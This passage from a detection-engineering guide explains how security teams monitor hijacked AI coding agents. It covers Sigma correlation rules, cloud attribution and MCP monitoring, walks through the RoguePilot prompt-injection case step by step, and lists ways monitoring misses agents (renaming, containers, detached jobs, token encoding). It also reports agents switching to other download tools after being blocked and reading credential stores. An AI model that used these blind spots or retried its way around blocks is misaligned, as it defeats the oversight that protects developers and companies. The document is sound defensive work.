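This rule is easy to understand, but it can easily miss attacks. Elastic's permission-bypass rule looks for Claude Code by its folder, `claude/versions`, as well as by name, which suggests that the program's file name isn't always "claude". If the agent first moves into the `.aws` folder, its command line may not contain the full path. If it uses a Python script or its built-in tool, the rule may have nothing to match. Elastic found a similar weakness in rules that look for Amazon's command-line program. According to a rule description on detection.fyi, a site that republishes detection rules, malware usually calls Amazon's services through code libraries instead, so Elastic added a rule that doesn't depend on the program's name.

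The improved version looks for two events in order, whatever command the agent chooses:

```yaml
name: secret_read
logsource:
  product: macos
  category: file_access
detection:
  under_agent:
    AgentId|exists: true
  aws:
    TargetFilename|endswith: '/.aws/credentials'
  ssh:
    TargetFilename|contains: '/.ssh/id_'
  condition: under_agent and (aws or ssh)
---
name: new_destination
logsource:
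  product: macos
  category: network_connection
detection:
  under_agent:
    AgentId|exists: true
  unfamiliar:
    DestinationNew: true
  condition: under_agent and unfamiliar
---
title: Agent reads a secret, then contacts a new destination
correlation:
  type: temporal_ordered
  rules: [secret_read, new_destination]
  group-by: [AgentId]
  timespan: 10m
level: high
tags: [attack.t1552.001]
```

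The first part matches when an agent process or one of its descendants opens an AWS credentials file or an SSH key. The second matches when one of these processes contacts an unfamiliar destination. In the third part, `temporal_ordered` requires the events to happen in that order, `group-by` requires them to share an agent process, and `timespan` allows up to ten minutes between them. In the running example, the gap was nine seconds.

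`AgentId` and `DestinationNew` are not standard Sigma fields, so the SOC has to add them as events arrive. When a process starts, the SIEM checks whether it is a known agent. If it is, the SIEM sets `AgentId` to the process's own unique ID. Otherwise, the process inherits its parent's `AgentId`, if there is one. File and network events take the value from the process that caused them. For `DestinationNew`, the SIEM compares the destination with those the company's agents contacted over, say, the past 30 days.

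The second event makes high severity reasonable. Git may read an SSH key whenever the agent fetches code over SSH, and Amazon's command-line program reads the credentials file in normal use, so `secret_read` alone would raise many false alarms. But an attacker who uploads the keys to GitHub, or waits more than ten minutes, won't trigger the sequence. The SOC could keep `secret_read` as a low-severity record that analysts can search. It could also tag the sequence with T1567, Exfiltration Over Web Service, as long as analysts understand that the rule detects a connection and can't confirm an upload.

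### Where process ancestry fails

Both versions depend on process ancestry, which can point to the wrong program or stop short of the agent.

Renaming is the simplest problem. A rule with a fixed list of names will miss an agent's program if someone copies it under another name. Malware can also take an agent's name. Securonix's rule includes a filter for writers whose path ends in "/claude", so malware with that file name might escape the rule. Checking the installation path helps, and checking the vendor's code signature is better because renaming a program doesn't change its signature.

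Gemini CLI, however, runs in the computer's shared copy of Node, so its process name and signature identify only Node. Elastic's rules for sensitive files and for EDR alerts list "gemini-cli" as a process name, so they will probably miss these sessions. Adding "node" to the list would match every JavaScript program on the laptop. A better test is to look for the agent's package name in Node's arguments, as Elastic does in its permission-bypass rule.

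The editor's own terminal can cause the opposite error, where `AgentId` marks a developer's command as the agent's. In VS Code or Cursor, a command the developer types there may have the same ancestor processes as one the agent runs. Tool-call logs can separate the two, since a typed command has no matching tool call. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes collecting these logs from Cursor on more than 1,100 machines with a 280-line script. If the developer runs Claude Code inside the editor's terminal, both programs are ancestors, and the one nearer to the command should set `AgentId`.

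With remote development, the editor's window is on the laptop, but its terminal and files are on a server. The laptop's EDR records the connection to the server but not the commands run there. The server needs its own sensor, and its rules need different parent process names because the agent may run under the editor's server program instead of the editor.

Containers can break the chain of processes linked to an agent, even on a single machine. If an agent runs a command through Docker, the container service starts the new process, so `AgentId` reaches the `docker` command but not the new process. On Linux, a kernel sensor can still record that process, but not link it to the agent. On a Mac, containers run in a virtual machine that the laptop's EDR may not be able to monitor. The `docker` command is still visible in both cases, and a SOC could alert when an agent's descendant uses it to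 give a container access to the home directory.

Detached processes are the hardest case. When a parent exits, the operating system assigns its children to another process, which on macOS is `launchd`. In the July case, Elastic's EDR flagged the tunnelling program ngrok first under a shell and later also under `launchd`. Saving `AgentId` when a process starts solves the problem for a program that merely outlives its parent. So does Claude Code's `TRACEPARENT` variable, if the sensor records it.

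Neither works for a LaunchAgent or a scheduled job, because the system starts the program and the agent is never its ancestor. The SOC can instead link the program to the agent through the file that defines the job. When an agent's descendant writes a LaunchAgent, the SIEM can store the path of the program named in it, then give that program the same `AgentId` when `launchd` starts it. For this to work, the sensor has to record the file's contents, or a script has to collect them, and the SIEM has to keep the link for as long as the LaunchAgent is installed.

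## Writing rules for cloud accounts, build pipelines and tool servers

Cloud logs don't include process ancestry from the laptop. When a call uses Mira's AWS key, CloudTrail records the key and its owner, but not whether a person or an agent made the call. How well cloud rules work therefore depends largely on which credentials the company gives its agents.

### Separating agents from developers in the cloud log

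AWS warns that developers often let coding agents use the developers' own administrator roles. A role is a set of permissions that a user or program can take on temporarily. Sharing a role also weakens detection, because a rule that compares Mira's activity with her history can't separate her work from her agent's.

| Arrangement | What CloudTrail records | What a rule can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
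| Developer's own key | The developer | Whether the account did something unusual | The developer and the agent share one history |
| Separate role for agents | The agent role, on every call | Whether an agent did something no agent should | The developer or a hijacked agent may choose another role |
| Session tags | Labels on the request for a role | Which tool server or kind of agent asked for the role | The program requesting the role sets the labels |
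| MCP server run by AWS | The server's name | Whether the call came through that server | Calls from a shell have no mark |
| Workload identity | An identity for each running agent | Which agent made the call | AWS's version is a preview for hosted agents |
| Trusted identity propagation | The person, agent and agent session | What one agent session did | Detecting the agent on a laptop is only best-effort |

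A separate role for agents is the best starting point for most companies, because it needs no new product and allows simple rules. For example, few coding tasks require an agent to create access keys, so a SOC can alert on every attempt by an agent role. The same rule for developers' roles would need exceptions.

Session tags are harder to use because they appear in the `AssumeRole` event, which records the request for the role, and the SOC has to match later calls to that event by session name. AWS's *Enrich CloudTrail events by adding resource tag keys* describes a way to add tags to each event, but only in an event data store, which is a database inside CloudTrail. A SIEM that collects the ordinary log files may not receive these added tags.

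AWS's own MCP servers mark the calls they make to other AWS services, but moving agents to these servers can break existing rules. The source address field contains the server's name, so a rule for unfamiliar addresses has no address to check. AWS also classes these calls as data events, which are logged only if a company turns that logging on. If the agent runs the AWS command-line program in a shell instead, the call bypasses the server and isn't marked.

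Workload identity gives each running program its own identity, so several agents don't have to share one role. AWS announced a preview of this for agents in December 2026. According to ICTjournal's *AWS lance de nouveaux outils pour fiabiliser et sécuriser les agents IA* (2026), AWS creates the identity at run time, and companies can trace each agent's actions in CloudTrail. 林 (2026) reports in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* that the preview natively supports Amazon's Kubernetes service and Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for hosting agents. The preview doesn't yet solve the problem on Mira's laptop.

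These credentials are also short-lived. One type of token lasts an hour at most, and certificates last 12 hours by default. In the running example, the attacker waited more than five hours to use Mira's key, so a one-hour token would have expired. An attacker who automated the theft could still use the token before it expired.

*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) demonstrates a small program that supplies AWS credentials on laptops. The program looks for environment variables that agents set, such as Claude Code's session ID, and passes them to a sign-in service. A feature of macOS 27 lets the service verify that the request came from an unaltered copy of the program. The resulting CloudTrail event recorded the person, the agent, the agent session and the laptop's serial number.

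This would give a SOC the shared identifier that EDR and cloud records lack. If an attacker stole and used the temporary credentials, CloudTrail would presumably still show the agent session. But Steele notes that a malicious agent could start the program with a clean environment, which would make its activity look like the developer's. Steele designed the demonstration to improve operations, not to lock systems down, and had not closely reviewed its AI-generated code.

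### Rules for the stolen key

The table gives a starting rule for each step an intruder might take with Mira's key. The thresholds are suggestions.

| Behaviour | ATT&CK technique | CloudTrail event | Starting condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key appears in a new place | T1078.004, Cloud Accounts | Any call, often `GetCallerIdentity` | A network this key hasn't used in 30 days |
| A burst of discovery calls | T1580, Cloud Infrastructure Discovery | `DescribeInstances`, `ListBuckets` | Ten or more different calls in five minutes, if unusual for this identity |
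| A read of a secret store | T1555.006, Cloud Secrets Management Stores | `GetSecretValue` | A secret this identity hasn't read before |
| A new access key | T1098.001, Additional Cloud Credentials | `CreateAccessKey` | Any attempt by an agent role, or a key for another user |
| A new role or wider permissions | T1098.003, Additional Cloud Roles | `CreateRole`, `AttachUserPolicy` | Any attempt by an agent role |
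| Bulk reads of storage | T1530, Data from Cloud Storage | `GetObject`, a data event | Far more objects than this identity normally reads |

Discovery bursts are the least reliable of these signs. AWS notes that agents can make thousands of calls in seconds, so an agent investigating a broken deployment could easily exceed the threshold. The rule works better when agents have their own role, because the SIEM can then compare each agent with other agents.

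Rules should match failed calls as well as successful ones, because a failed call can be the first sign of an attack. In an attack that AWS reconstructs from CloudTrail, the first suspicious event was a refused attempt to create a user called "adm1n". About an hour and a half later, the intruder ran an AI model on the company's account.

Alerting on single events causes many false alarms because developers travel and change networks. The rule below, also in the style of Sigma, fires only after a key is used from a new network to assume a role and that role is used to read stored data.

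```yaml
name: role_from_new_network
logsource:
  product: aws
  service: cloudtrail
detection:
  role:
    eventSource: sts.amazonaws.com
    eventName: AssumeRole
  unfamiliar:
    NetworkNew: true
  condition: role and unfamiliar
---
name: object_read
logsource:
  product: aws
  service: cloudtrail
detection:
  read:
    eventSource: s3.amazonaws.com
    eventName: GetObject
  condition: read
---
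title: Key on a new network takes a role, then reads data
correlation:
  type: temporal_ordered
  rules: [role_from_new_network, object_read]
  aliases:
    session:
      role_from_new_network: responseElements.credentials.accessKeyId
      object_read: userIdentity.accessKeyId
  group-by: [session]
  timespan: 1h
level: high
tags: [attack.t1078.004, attack.t1530]
```

`NetworkNew` works like `DestinationNew` in the laptop rule, but compares the source network with those the key used over the past 30 days. When AWS grants a role, it issues a temporary key. That key's ID appears in the response to `AssumeRole` and then as the caller's key in each `GetObject` event. `aliases` handles the change of key by treating these two fields as one value called `session`. In the running example, the events were less than three minutes apart.

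The rule works only if the attacker uses a different network. If the hijacked agent makes the AWS calls itself, they come from Mira's usual address, and only the rules on secrets, keys and volume can match. An agent could also start a cloud function, which runs under its own role, so the function's actions carry neither Mira's identity nor any MCP mark.

### RoguePilot and hosted development environments

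A GitHub Codespace is a development environment that runs in a container in the cloud, with an editor and Copilot included. Orca Security discovered an attack on it called RoguePilot, which worked as follows:

1. The attacker opened an issue with hidden instructions and prepared a pull request.
2. A developer opened a Codespace from the issue, and Copilot automatically received the issue's text as a prompt.
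3. Copilot followed the instructions and checked out the pull request. It contained a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, which led to the environment's secrets.
4. Copilot read the secrets through the link, because its safeguard against leaving the project folder didn't check where links led.
5. Copilot created a file that made the editor contact the attacker's server, with a GitHub token in the request.

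The token gave read and write access to the repository, so the attacker could take over the repository. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that Microsoft had patched the flaw. The case was research, and Orca described no known victims. The closest ATT&CK labels are T1698 for the injection and T1528 for the stolen token.

Orca doesn't say which log would show the attack, but the attack's steps suggest that the best evidence would have been Copilot's tool-call records, if the company had set up their export inside the Codespace and included arguments. EDR on the developer's laptop would have recorded little more than a connection to GitHub. The tool-call records would have shown the checkout, the read and the new file. The read would have named only the link to the secrets file, so a rule looking for the file's own path would have missed it. The records also wouldn't have shown the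 theft itself, because the editor, rather than a Copilot tool, sent the secrets out.

A better rule would search tool arguments for text in the format of a GitHub token. In RoguePilot, the token was in the file that Copilot created. The rule would fail if an attacker told the agent to encode the token first, as in the July 2026 attempt on Gemini CLI's repository.

GitHub's audit log could show the next stage, when the attacker used the token to change the repository. Normally only the Codespace uses that token, so its use from another network would be suspicious. An alert on such use would come after the theft, but perhaps before the company released the altered code.

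GitHub also hosts an agent that writes pull requests without running in a developer's editor. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) showed how an issue written by an outsider could lead this agent to insert a backdoor once a maintainer assigned the issue to it. The attack doesn't leak credentials, and writing code is the agent's normal job, but a SOC could still flag agent-written pull requests that began with an outsider's issue and change dependencies or build workflows. This rule would send risky changes for closer review, but it wouldn't identify a backdoor in ordinary code.

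### Agents in build pipelines

Build pipelines often hold valuable secrets. Claude Code's GitHub Action runs the agent in build workflows, and Microsoft's *AI and agents* mentions a prompt injection route in the action that gave access to workflow secrets under certain conditions.

Pipeline agents are easier to write rules for than agents on laptops because each job has a narrow purpose. A job that labels issues has no reason to publish a package, for instance. Useful alerts include:

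- The job contacts an address outside its approved list, as the hidden text in the April 2026 issue on Codex's repository requested.
- The job reads a secret that its workflow doesn't normally use.
- A labelling or review job pushes code, changes a workflow or publishes a package.
- Somebody uses the job's cloud credentials after the job has ended.

The last rule is useful because it doesn't depend on how the attacker obtained the credentials. To write it for AWS, the company can put the workflow's run number in the role's session name. The SIEM then compares the time of each CloudTrail event with the run's end time in the job log, allowing a few minutes for delays. The rule misses an attacker who uses the credentials while the job is still running.

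### MCP servers

The monitoring company Datadog has published example rules for MCP servers. Mooney's *MCP security risks* bases them on three signs: an unusual number of tool calls, a rise in failed calls and unusual arguments in those calls. Server operators decide what to log, so a company has more control over the records from servers it runs itself.

The volume rule raises an alert when a server receives an unusual number of calls. A SOC can limit it to high-risk tools. The rule would probably miss a theft that needs only one call, and a developer starting a large task could trigger a false alert.

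The rule for failed calls detects increases in HTTP status codes 401 (failed sign-in) and 500 (server error). It leaves out 403, the usual code when a server has identified the caller but refuses permission. A SOC should add it, since an agent that tries to reach a restricted resource with valid credentials would normally receive a 403. MCP servers can also report a tool's failure in the `isError` field of an otherwise successful reply, which a rule that checks only HTTP codes would miss.

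To detect injection, Mooney suggests looking for characters that join commands, such as semicolons, and for arguments that differ from a tool's past arguments. These attacks target the server, which might execute text from an argument as a database query or shell command. Mooney considers semicolons uncommon in MCP calls, which may be true for a tool that searches tickets, but coding agents often send tools whole scripts or database queries, where semicolons are normal. The rule therefore suits tools with short, structured arguments. Mooney also suggests combining it with the volume rule, because a surge of calls followed by strange arguments is a stronger sign of probing.

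Mooney lists changed tool descriptions as something to monitor but gives no rule. The model reads a tool's description to decide how to use the tool, so an attacker can hide instructions there after a company has approved the server. An MCP gateway could store a fingerprint of each tool's name, description and parameters at approval, then compare it with the current version whenever an agent requests the list of tools. Any difference would raise an alert showing the old and new text side by side. The alert fits the ATLAS label AML.T0011.002 (Poisoned AI Agent Tool). Updates will cause false alarms, but a SOC can close many by checking the server's release notes. The gateway can't check servers that agents connect to directly.

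AWS's managed MCP server is one of the easier tool servers to monitor, because CloudTrail records each authenticated tool call with its arguments, response and session ID. CloudTrail also records when a user authorises a new MCP client, including the address AWS redirects the user to after sign-in. A SOC could alert when a client is authorised with an unfamiliar redirect address and tool calls follow. Detection rules need to use the tool names as they appear in CloudTrail, which omits the prefix that the agent displays.

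### What the cloud providers detect themselves

By late 2026, the three largest cloud providers offered threat detection for AI agents or the models behind them, but each service covered only certain agents.

| Service | What it covers | Main detections |
|---|---|---|
| AWS GuardDuty AI Protection | Calls to models on Bedrock and SageMaker AI | Unusual model use, unusual volumes of text, direct prompt injection |
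| Google Agent Platform Threat Detection (preview) | Agents on Google's Agent Runtime | Malicious programs, searches for credentials, reverse shells, data exports |
| Microsoft Defender with Agent 365 (preview) | Agents enrolled in Agent 365, including local agents on supported computers | Prompt attacks, unsafe tool calls, exposed credentials, data theft |

GuardDuty's AI findings all have low severity by default. According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types*, the injection finding appears only when a separate AWS filter, Bedrock Guardrails, detects a direct attack with high confidence, and the finding doesn't cover indirect injection. If Mira's agent calls Anthropic's API directly, GuardDuty has no record of the model call.

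GuardDuty's other detections may be more useful here. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection* lists findings for removed guardrails, disabled model logging and credentials stolen from Amazon's virtual servers. In July 2026, AWS added a finding for credentials from its container service that appear on another host within AWS, according to IAMTrail's *GuardDuty Announcements*. This could help detect an attacker who uses a hosted agent's credentials from their own AWS server, which a rule that looks only for non-Amazon addresses would miss.

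Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes sensors inside the agent's environment and rules that run over audit logs. One log rule fires when an agent's account checks its own permissions. The severity is low if Google allowed the request and high if it refused. Another rule assigns high severity when BigQuery data is copied outside the organisation. Some of the detectors in the environment could raise many false alarms for coding agents, which have legitimate reasons to start shells and compilers. A sensor can take up to a minute to start, so it may miss the beginning of a short job.

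Microsoft's service comes closest to covering Mira's laptop. It inspects prompts, tool calls and tool responses, which can carry indirect injections, and it can block an action before it runs. But it requires an Agent 365 licence and a supported endpoint, so a SOC should check that each of its agents is covered before relying on it.

Companies can also write rules for agents they host. An Elastic rule on detection.fyi searches prompts sent to Bedrock AgentCore for requests to reveal cloud credentials. It checks only the caller's prompt, so it would miss the same request on a web page that the agent fetches later.

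Since September 2026, AWS has offered a library of optional GuardDuty rules, each mapped to ATT&CK, for the ordinary cloud events in this section. IAMTrail reports that the rules have a dry-run mode that counts matches without raising alerts. A SOC could find out how much of agents' normal work a rule would flag by running it in this mode for a few weeks in an account the agents use.

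## Telling a hijacked agent from ordinary agent work

Ordinary coding agents regularly do things that SOCs treat as signs of an intruder. They read stored credentials, download programs with unusual tools and try another way when something blocks them. A hijacked agent does the same things, so even when a rule fires as designed, the analyst may not be able to tell whether anyone has attacked the company.

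### What agents trigger in ordinary use

Sophos examined seven days of data from June 2026 on programs that coding agents started on customers' Windows computers, and counted the machines on which these programs triggered a rule. Among rules that block an action, Credential Access made up 56.2% of the hits and Execution 28.8%. Among silent rules, which record activity without blocking it, the largest groups were evasion (38.5%) and command and control (34.0%). Sophos attributes these hits to agents making network calls, starting other programs and using command lines that resemble an attacker's.

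The credential rule with the most hits detects programs that decrypt login data saved in a browser. In one example, Claude Code was automating a browser with GStack, a popular add-on that decrypts this data through PowerShell. Sophos considers the activity almost certainly harmless but still thinks the rule should have fired. In another session, which the developer had started with permission checks turned off, Claude closed the browser, ran a Python script that read the browser's credential store, and listed the entries in Windows Credential Manager.

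Agents can also be as persistent as a human intruder. In one case, Codex tried to download a Python installer from python.org, the official site, using certutil, a Windows certificate tool that attackers often misuse for downloads. Sophos blocked it, and one second later Codex tried again with a different output path. About ten minutes after that, it tried several more variations and then switched to bitsadmin, another Windows tool that can download files, which Sophos also blocked. Switching tools like this used to distinguish an active attacker from a simple script, but Sophos now sees harmless agents do it routinely. David C's advice to watch for failed tool calls is harder to follow as a result, because ordinary agents also fail and retry.

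Sophos does not conclude that this activity was malicious, or that it was safe because an agent did it. It calls the data "a first-pass, short signal dump" and says the change in customers' telemetry is not yet large. The percentages are shares of hits, and Sophos doesn't give the number of machines or agent sessions, so readers can't work out from them how often an agent triggers a rule.

Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reports a larger count from Intezer, a company that sells automated alert triage. Of about 16.9 million alerts, some 73,000 (0.43%) involved AI tools. The monthly number of these alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, which is nearly eightfold. Fishbein sorted them into three groups:

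- Noise (94.1%) is legitimate activity that triggered a detection written before AI agents existed.
- A security risk (5.8%) is a genuine exposure without a compromise, such as an agent running with its permission checks turned off.
- A real attack (0.02%, or about 15 alerts) is a confirmed compromise or attacker operation.

None of the confirmed attacks came through a company's own agent. The real attacks Fishbein describes were phishing that used AI companies' names as bait. The 94.1% false-alarm rate covers alerts about email and sign-ins as well as coding agents.

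Intezer has a commercial interest in this result, since many false alarms are a good reason to buy automated triage, and it sorted the alerts itself. Fishbein doesn't say whether anyone checked the text that the agents had read before they acted. If nobody did, a few hijacked agents could have been counted as noise, because their commands would look like developer work. Intezer's system also closed 81.7% of the alerts automatically but judged only 79.8% benign, so it must have closed at least 1.9%, or about 1,400 alerts, without a benign verdict.

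Severity labels were a poor guide in these data. A single detection at one customer produced 55% of all alerts with a "critical" verdict. A coding agent triggered it while setting up a shell environment with Expand.exe, a standard Windows program.

### Detecting changes to an agent's memory and settings

Sophos and Intezer had no set of known hijackings to measure their rules against. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) ran both attacks and ordinary work through the same detectors. The attacks changed the memory, instruction and configuration files that shape an agent's later behaviour. An agent is allowed to update some of these files itself, so the operating system may record a harmful change and a normal one identically.

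The researchers used a lightweight agent modelled on OpenClaw and gave it four kinds of work on Linux: coding, research, system operations and general office tasks. They used 176 ordinary runs to train the detectors that needed training. They measured false alarms on another 60 runs, which covered 20 tasks, each done three times. The agent changed its own state files in 32 of those 60 runs.

In 35 of the 55 attack runs, planted text led the agent to make a lasting change. In the other 20, the researchers made the change directly under the agent's account, because they were studying what happens after a hijack, not how to cause one.

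| Detector | When it raises an alert | Attacks detected | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | A state file differs before and after the run | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | The agent or a program it started changes a state file | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | A program makes six system calls in an order not seen in training | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | The links between processes and files look abnormal | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
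| B1 | A change has an unusual size or timing | 19 of 23 | 10 of 60 |
| B2 | The same test, with a separate baseline for each kind of work | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Logistic regression | A weighted score of size, timing and similar features is high | 15 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| CART | A decision tree classifies those features as an attack | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |
| FIGS | Several small trees added together do so | 13 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

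UNICORN couldn't process every run, so its totals are smaller. The last five detectors need a file change of measurable size, so they couldn't assess 32 of the 55 attacks. This makes CART's low false-alarm rate less impressive, since it detected 15 of the 55.

Chen and colleagues wrote the Falco rule for this test, so the result is weak evidence about Falco's standard rules. All 21 of the rule's false alarms came from the 32 runs in which the agent had legitimately updated its own files. AIDE flagged all 32. Both were in effect detecting changes, whether or not an attacker had caused them. STIDE, by contrast, also flagged 26 of the 28 runs in which the agent changed no state files.

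Process ancestry didn't distinguish attacks from ordinary runs either. In all 21 attacks and all 21 matching ordinary runs, the logs showed which file had changed and that the agent had written to it. Ancestry is still needed to connect a change to an agent.

### Why most alerts are false when attacks are rare

The Falco rule detected 78% of attacks and flagged 35% of ordinary runs. Those rates may sound tolerable, but the share of alerts that are real also depends on how common attacks are. If *p* is the share of sessions with an attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of alerts that are real is:

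*d* × *p* / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Suppose one session in 1,000 contains an attack. In 100,000 sessions, the rule detects about 78 of the 100 attacks. It also fires on 35% of the 99,900 ordinary sessions, which is 34,965 false alarms, so about one alert in 450 is real. At five minutes per alert, an analyst would work for more than 37 hours, on average, to reach one attack.

The attack rate in this calculation is invented, and the true rate at most companies is probably lower. At one attack per 10,000 sessions, about one alert in 4,500 would be real. The calculation also assumes that the company's sessions and the kinds of attack it faces resemble those in the test, and that each session produces at most one alert. The test was also small. Chen and colleagues give 95% intervals of 67% to 89% for Falco's detection rate and 20% to 48% for its false-alarm rate. At the original attack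 rate, combining the ends of those intervals gives a range from about one real alert in 230 to about one in 720.

A better detection rate would hardly help. Even if Falco detected every attack, only about one alert in 350 would be real. For half of the alerts to be real at the current detection rate, the rule could fire on only about one ordinary session in 1,280. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) likewise argued that the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector's usefulness.

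More specialised detectors have the same difficulty. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector based on which tools an agent calls and in what order. It scored a randomly chosen attack session higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one 87.9% of the time. With attacks in 2% of sessions, it still raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At one attack per 1,000 sessions, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, about one alert in 250 would be real.

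A rule that judges each tool call separately starts from an even lower base rate, because most calls in a hijacked session are ordinary. *AgentTracer* (2026) uses a test environment that imitates a long-running deployment, with about 3,000 background tool calls for every attack call.

### Exclusions and what they hide

Making a rule ignore coding agents would reduce these false alarms, but the rule could then miss a hijacked agent. Security Arsenal's *AI Coding Agents and EDR False Positives* (2026) includes a Sigma rule with this exclusion. It fires when somebody runs vaultcmd or cmdkey, two Windows programs that can list stored credentials, unless the parent program is `cursor.exe` or `claude-code.exe`. If an attacker hijacks Cursor and has it run cmdkey directly, the rule does not fire. In the calculation above, the exclusion reduces both the false alarm rate and the detection rate for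 these sessions to zero.

Security Arsenal warns that broad tuning could hide real credential theft, and recommends suppressing alerts only when the parent process is a verified agent. Verification can exclude an impostor but not a hijacked agent, which is the genuine program with the vendor's valid signature. This rule doesn't check the signature, so it would miss even an impostor.

The exclusion could give a SOC a blind spot without removing many of the false alarms. *FP*, a customer's post on the forum of the security company Rapid7, shows Claude Code running on Windows as `claude.exe`, which the rule's filter doesn't match. The rule also still fires when an agent runs cmdkey through a shell, because the direct parent is then the shell.

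The Rapid7 customer chose a narrower exception. Claude Code had triggered a high-priority rule for disguised PowerShell commands while only checking which versions of Python were installed. The customer made that rule ignore any command containing a file-name prefix that Claude Code adds to its PowerShell calls. All other rules still apply, which limits the damage. But a hijacked Claude Code adds the same prefix, so this rule would miss its disguised commands. Excluding only the Python check, and only when it comes from the signed program, would be safer.

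Elastic's rule for sensitive files, described earlier, takes the opposite approach to Security Arsenal's and alerts because the program is an agent. Elastic considers access to credential stores unusual for these tools. The Sophos data suggest such access is fairly common on Windows, so a SOC that adopts the rule still needs a way to handle the benign alerts.

### Reducing noise without ignoring agents

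Giving a noisy rule a lower score is usually safer than suppressing it. Elastic's *Tuning detection signals* suggests lower risk scores for rules triggered by authorised activity, which keeps the alerts out of high-priority queues without deleting them. A SOC can copy a rule for agents and give the copy a low score, while the original keeps its high score for everything else. When an agent lists stored credentials, the copy creates an alert that an analyst will find if the same laptop later triggers something more serious, but probably nobody will look at it otherwise.

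A baseline compares activity with what is normal for a particular user or machine. According to Elastic, agents constantly read `.env` files, where developers keep connection settings. But if a laptop normally has about four reads of credential files a day, twenty in an hour outside the current project deserve attention. Baselines detect bulk collection well but are poor at detecting the theft of a single key. They also need enough history, and the gain can be small. In tests by Chen and colleagues, separate baselines for each kind of work reduced the number of runs with false alarms from 10 to 7 out of 60.

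Task context is more informative because it can distinguish a hijacked agent's action from an identical legitimate one. In one test in *HARDE* (2026), a user asked an agent to upload some new files to GitHub, and a planted instruction in a repository file led it to propose inviting a collaborator. Inviting a collaborator is normal on GitHub, but the monitor blocked it because the user hadn't asked for it and the idea came from the file. An analyst can make the same check by hand if the SOC has the developer's request or can ask for it. Requests are often vague, though, and "fix the deployment" could justify reading almost any cloud setting.

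Sequences reduce false alarms by requiring a second sign. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of the attacks detected by the Falco rule also involve a connection to an unfamiliar address, while only 1% of the false alarms do. About 63 of the earlier 78 real alerts would remain, along with about 350 of the 34,965 false ones, so roughly one alert in seven would be real. The improvement depends on the second sign being rare among harmless sessions that already triggered the first. A long session that changes many files probably also contacts more addresses, so the improvement in a real SOC would likely be smaller.

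Large monitoring services work on the same principle with more layers. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes two weeks of telemetry from its customers, containing 11.8 trillion events. Detectors, correlation and suppression reduced these to 81,573 high and critical alerts, an average of fewer than 50 per organisation. The alerts included an attack by password-stealing malware. Each layer increases the proportion of real attacks in what remains, but later layers can't detect an attack that an earlier one has dropped.

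Removing a permission can reduce alert noise and harm. If agents have no reason to list Windows credentials, a company can block the action and give the developer another way to supply a password. Prempti, the Falco extension described earlier, can enforce the block, and CNCF recommends starting in its monitor mode, which only logs what the rules would have blocked. However, a blocked agent may try several alternatives and trigger an alert with each one, as the Codex case shows. Providing an approved source for common downloads would prevent some of these attempts.

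Permissions are harder to remove when the agent needs them for its work. Chen and colleagues found that three Linux controls stopped all six methods they tried for changing an agent's memory file, but also blocked an update that the operator had approved. Making the file read-only stopped fewer attacks, because the agent could still delete or replace it. The researchers suggest sending approved updates through a separate trusted program, which would give a SOC a clear event to monitor.

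Fishbein recommends running agents in a container or virtual machine with restricted access. This limits what an agent can reach and makes its activity easier to distinguish from the developer's. The SOC would need a separate sensor inside the container or virtual machine.

For most SOCs, the best combination is probably to remove permissions that agents don't need, keep sequences of events at high severity, and lower the score of single events. An exclusion makes sense only for an exact, well-understood command that would be harmless even if an attacker had made the agent run it.

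### Elastic's investigation of a Claude Code session

In a July 2026 case from Elastic, shells running under Claude Code opened a tunnel on a developer's Mac. The case is a good model for triage because the evidence never settled whether the agent had been hijacked or was doing ordinary work. Two searches led to the Mac on 23 July. One began with the poor reputation of a domain that the agent's programs had contacted, and the other with endpoint alerts, including one for persistence created by an AI tool.

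Elastic first looked at the days before 23 July. On 20 July, its sensor flagged tunnel and VPN programs as malicious. The next day, a Python script contacted an analytics service, and the general-purpose program `cat` accessed Claude's memory file. Alerts for programs started by AI tools rose sharply on 22 July. None of this proved an attack, since security products often flag commercial VPN software, but it showed that other suspicious activity had preceded the events of 23 July.

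Elastic then rebuilt the session in order. Claude Code ran with options that let it skip approval. A shell kept requesting the application's login page until it answered, then logged in and fetched a summary of spending. The tunnel and the LaunchAgents came next, including a watchdog that ran every 60 seconds. Almost every piece of evidence had two plausible readings:

| Evidence | Ordinary explanation | Attack explanation |
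|---|---|---|
| Approval turned off | The developer wanted to work faster | Nobody checked the commands |
| Repeated requests, then a login | The agent was testing the developer's own dashboard | Somebody was using stolen credentials, or malware was contacting its server |
| A public tunnel to the Mac | The developer wanted to view the dashboard remotely | An outsider wanted a way in |
| LaunchAgents and a watchdog | The dashboard had to survive a restart | The attacker's access had to survive a restart |
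| A change to Claude's memory file | The agent was saving notes | An attacker was planting instructions |

The session's status messages included the Russian word for "check". Elastic notes that this seemed to point to a particular kind of attacker, but it could equally have come from a Russian-speaking developer. One alarming command printed Claude Code's own login token from the Mac's password store, but this is documented behaviour for the product.

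Elastic could not tell from the telemetry which of the two readings was correct, so it left its verdict open. It still treated the outcome as high severity, because a tunnel and LaunchAgents can expose an internal application to the internet regardless of who asked for them. Elastic advises analysts to identify the kind of service involved before relying on reputation scores, and to record both readings when the evidence supports both.

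Fishbein describes a similar case, in which an AI editor opened a tunnel with the user's own ngrok login, and classes it as a security risk with harmless intent. This classification seems useful for the Elastic case too, because a company can close an unauthorised tunnel the same day without knowing whether anyone hijacked the agent.

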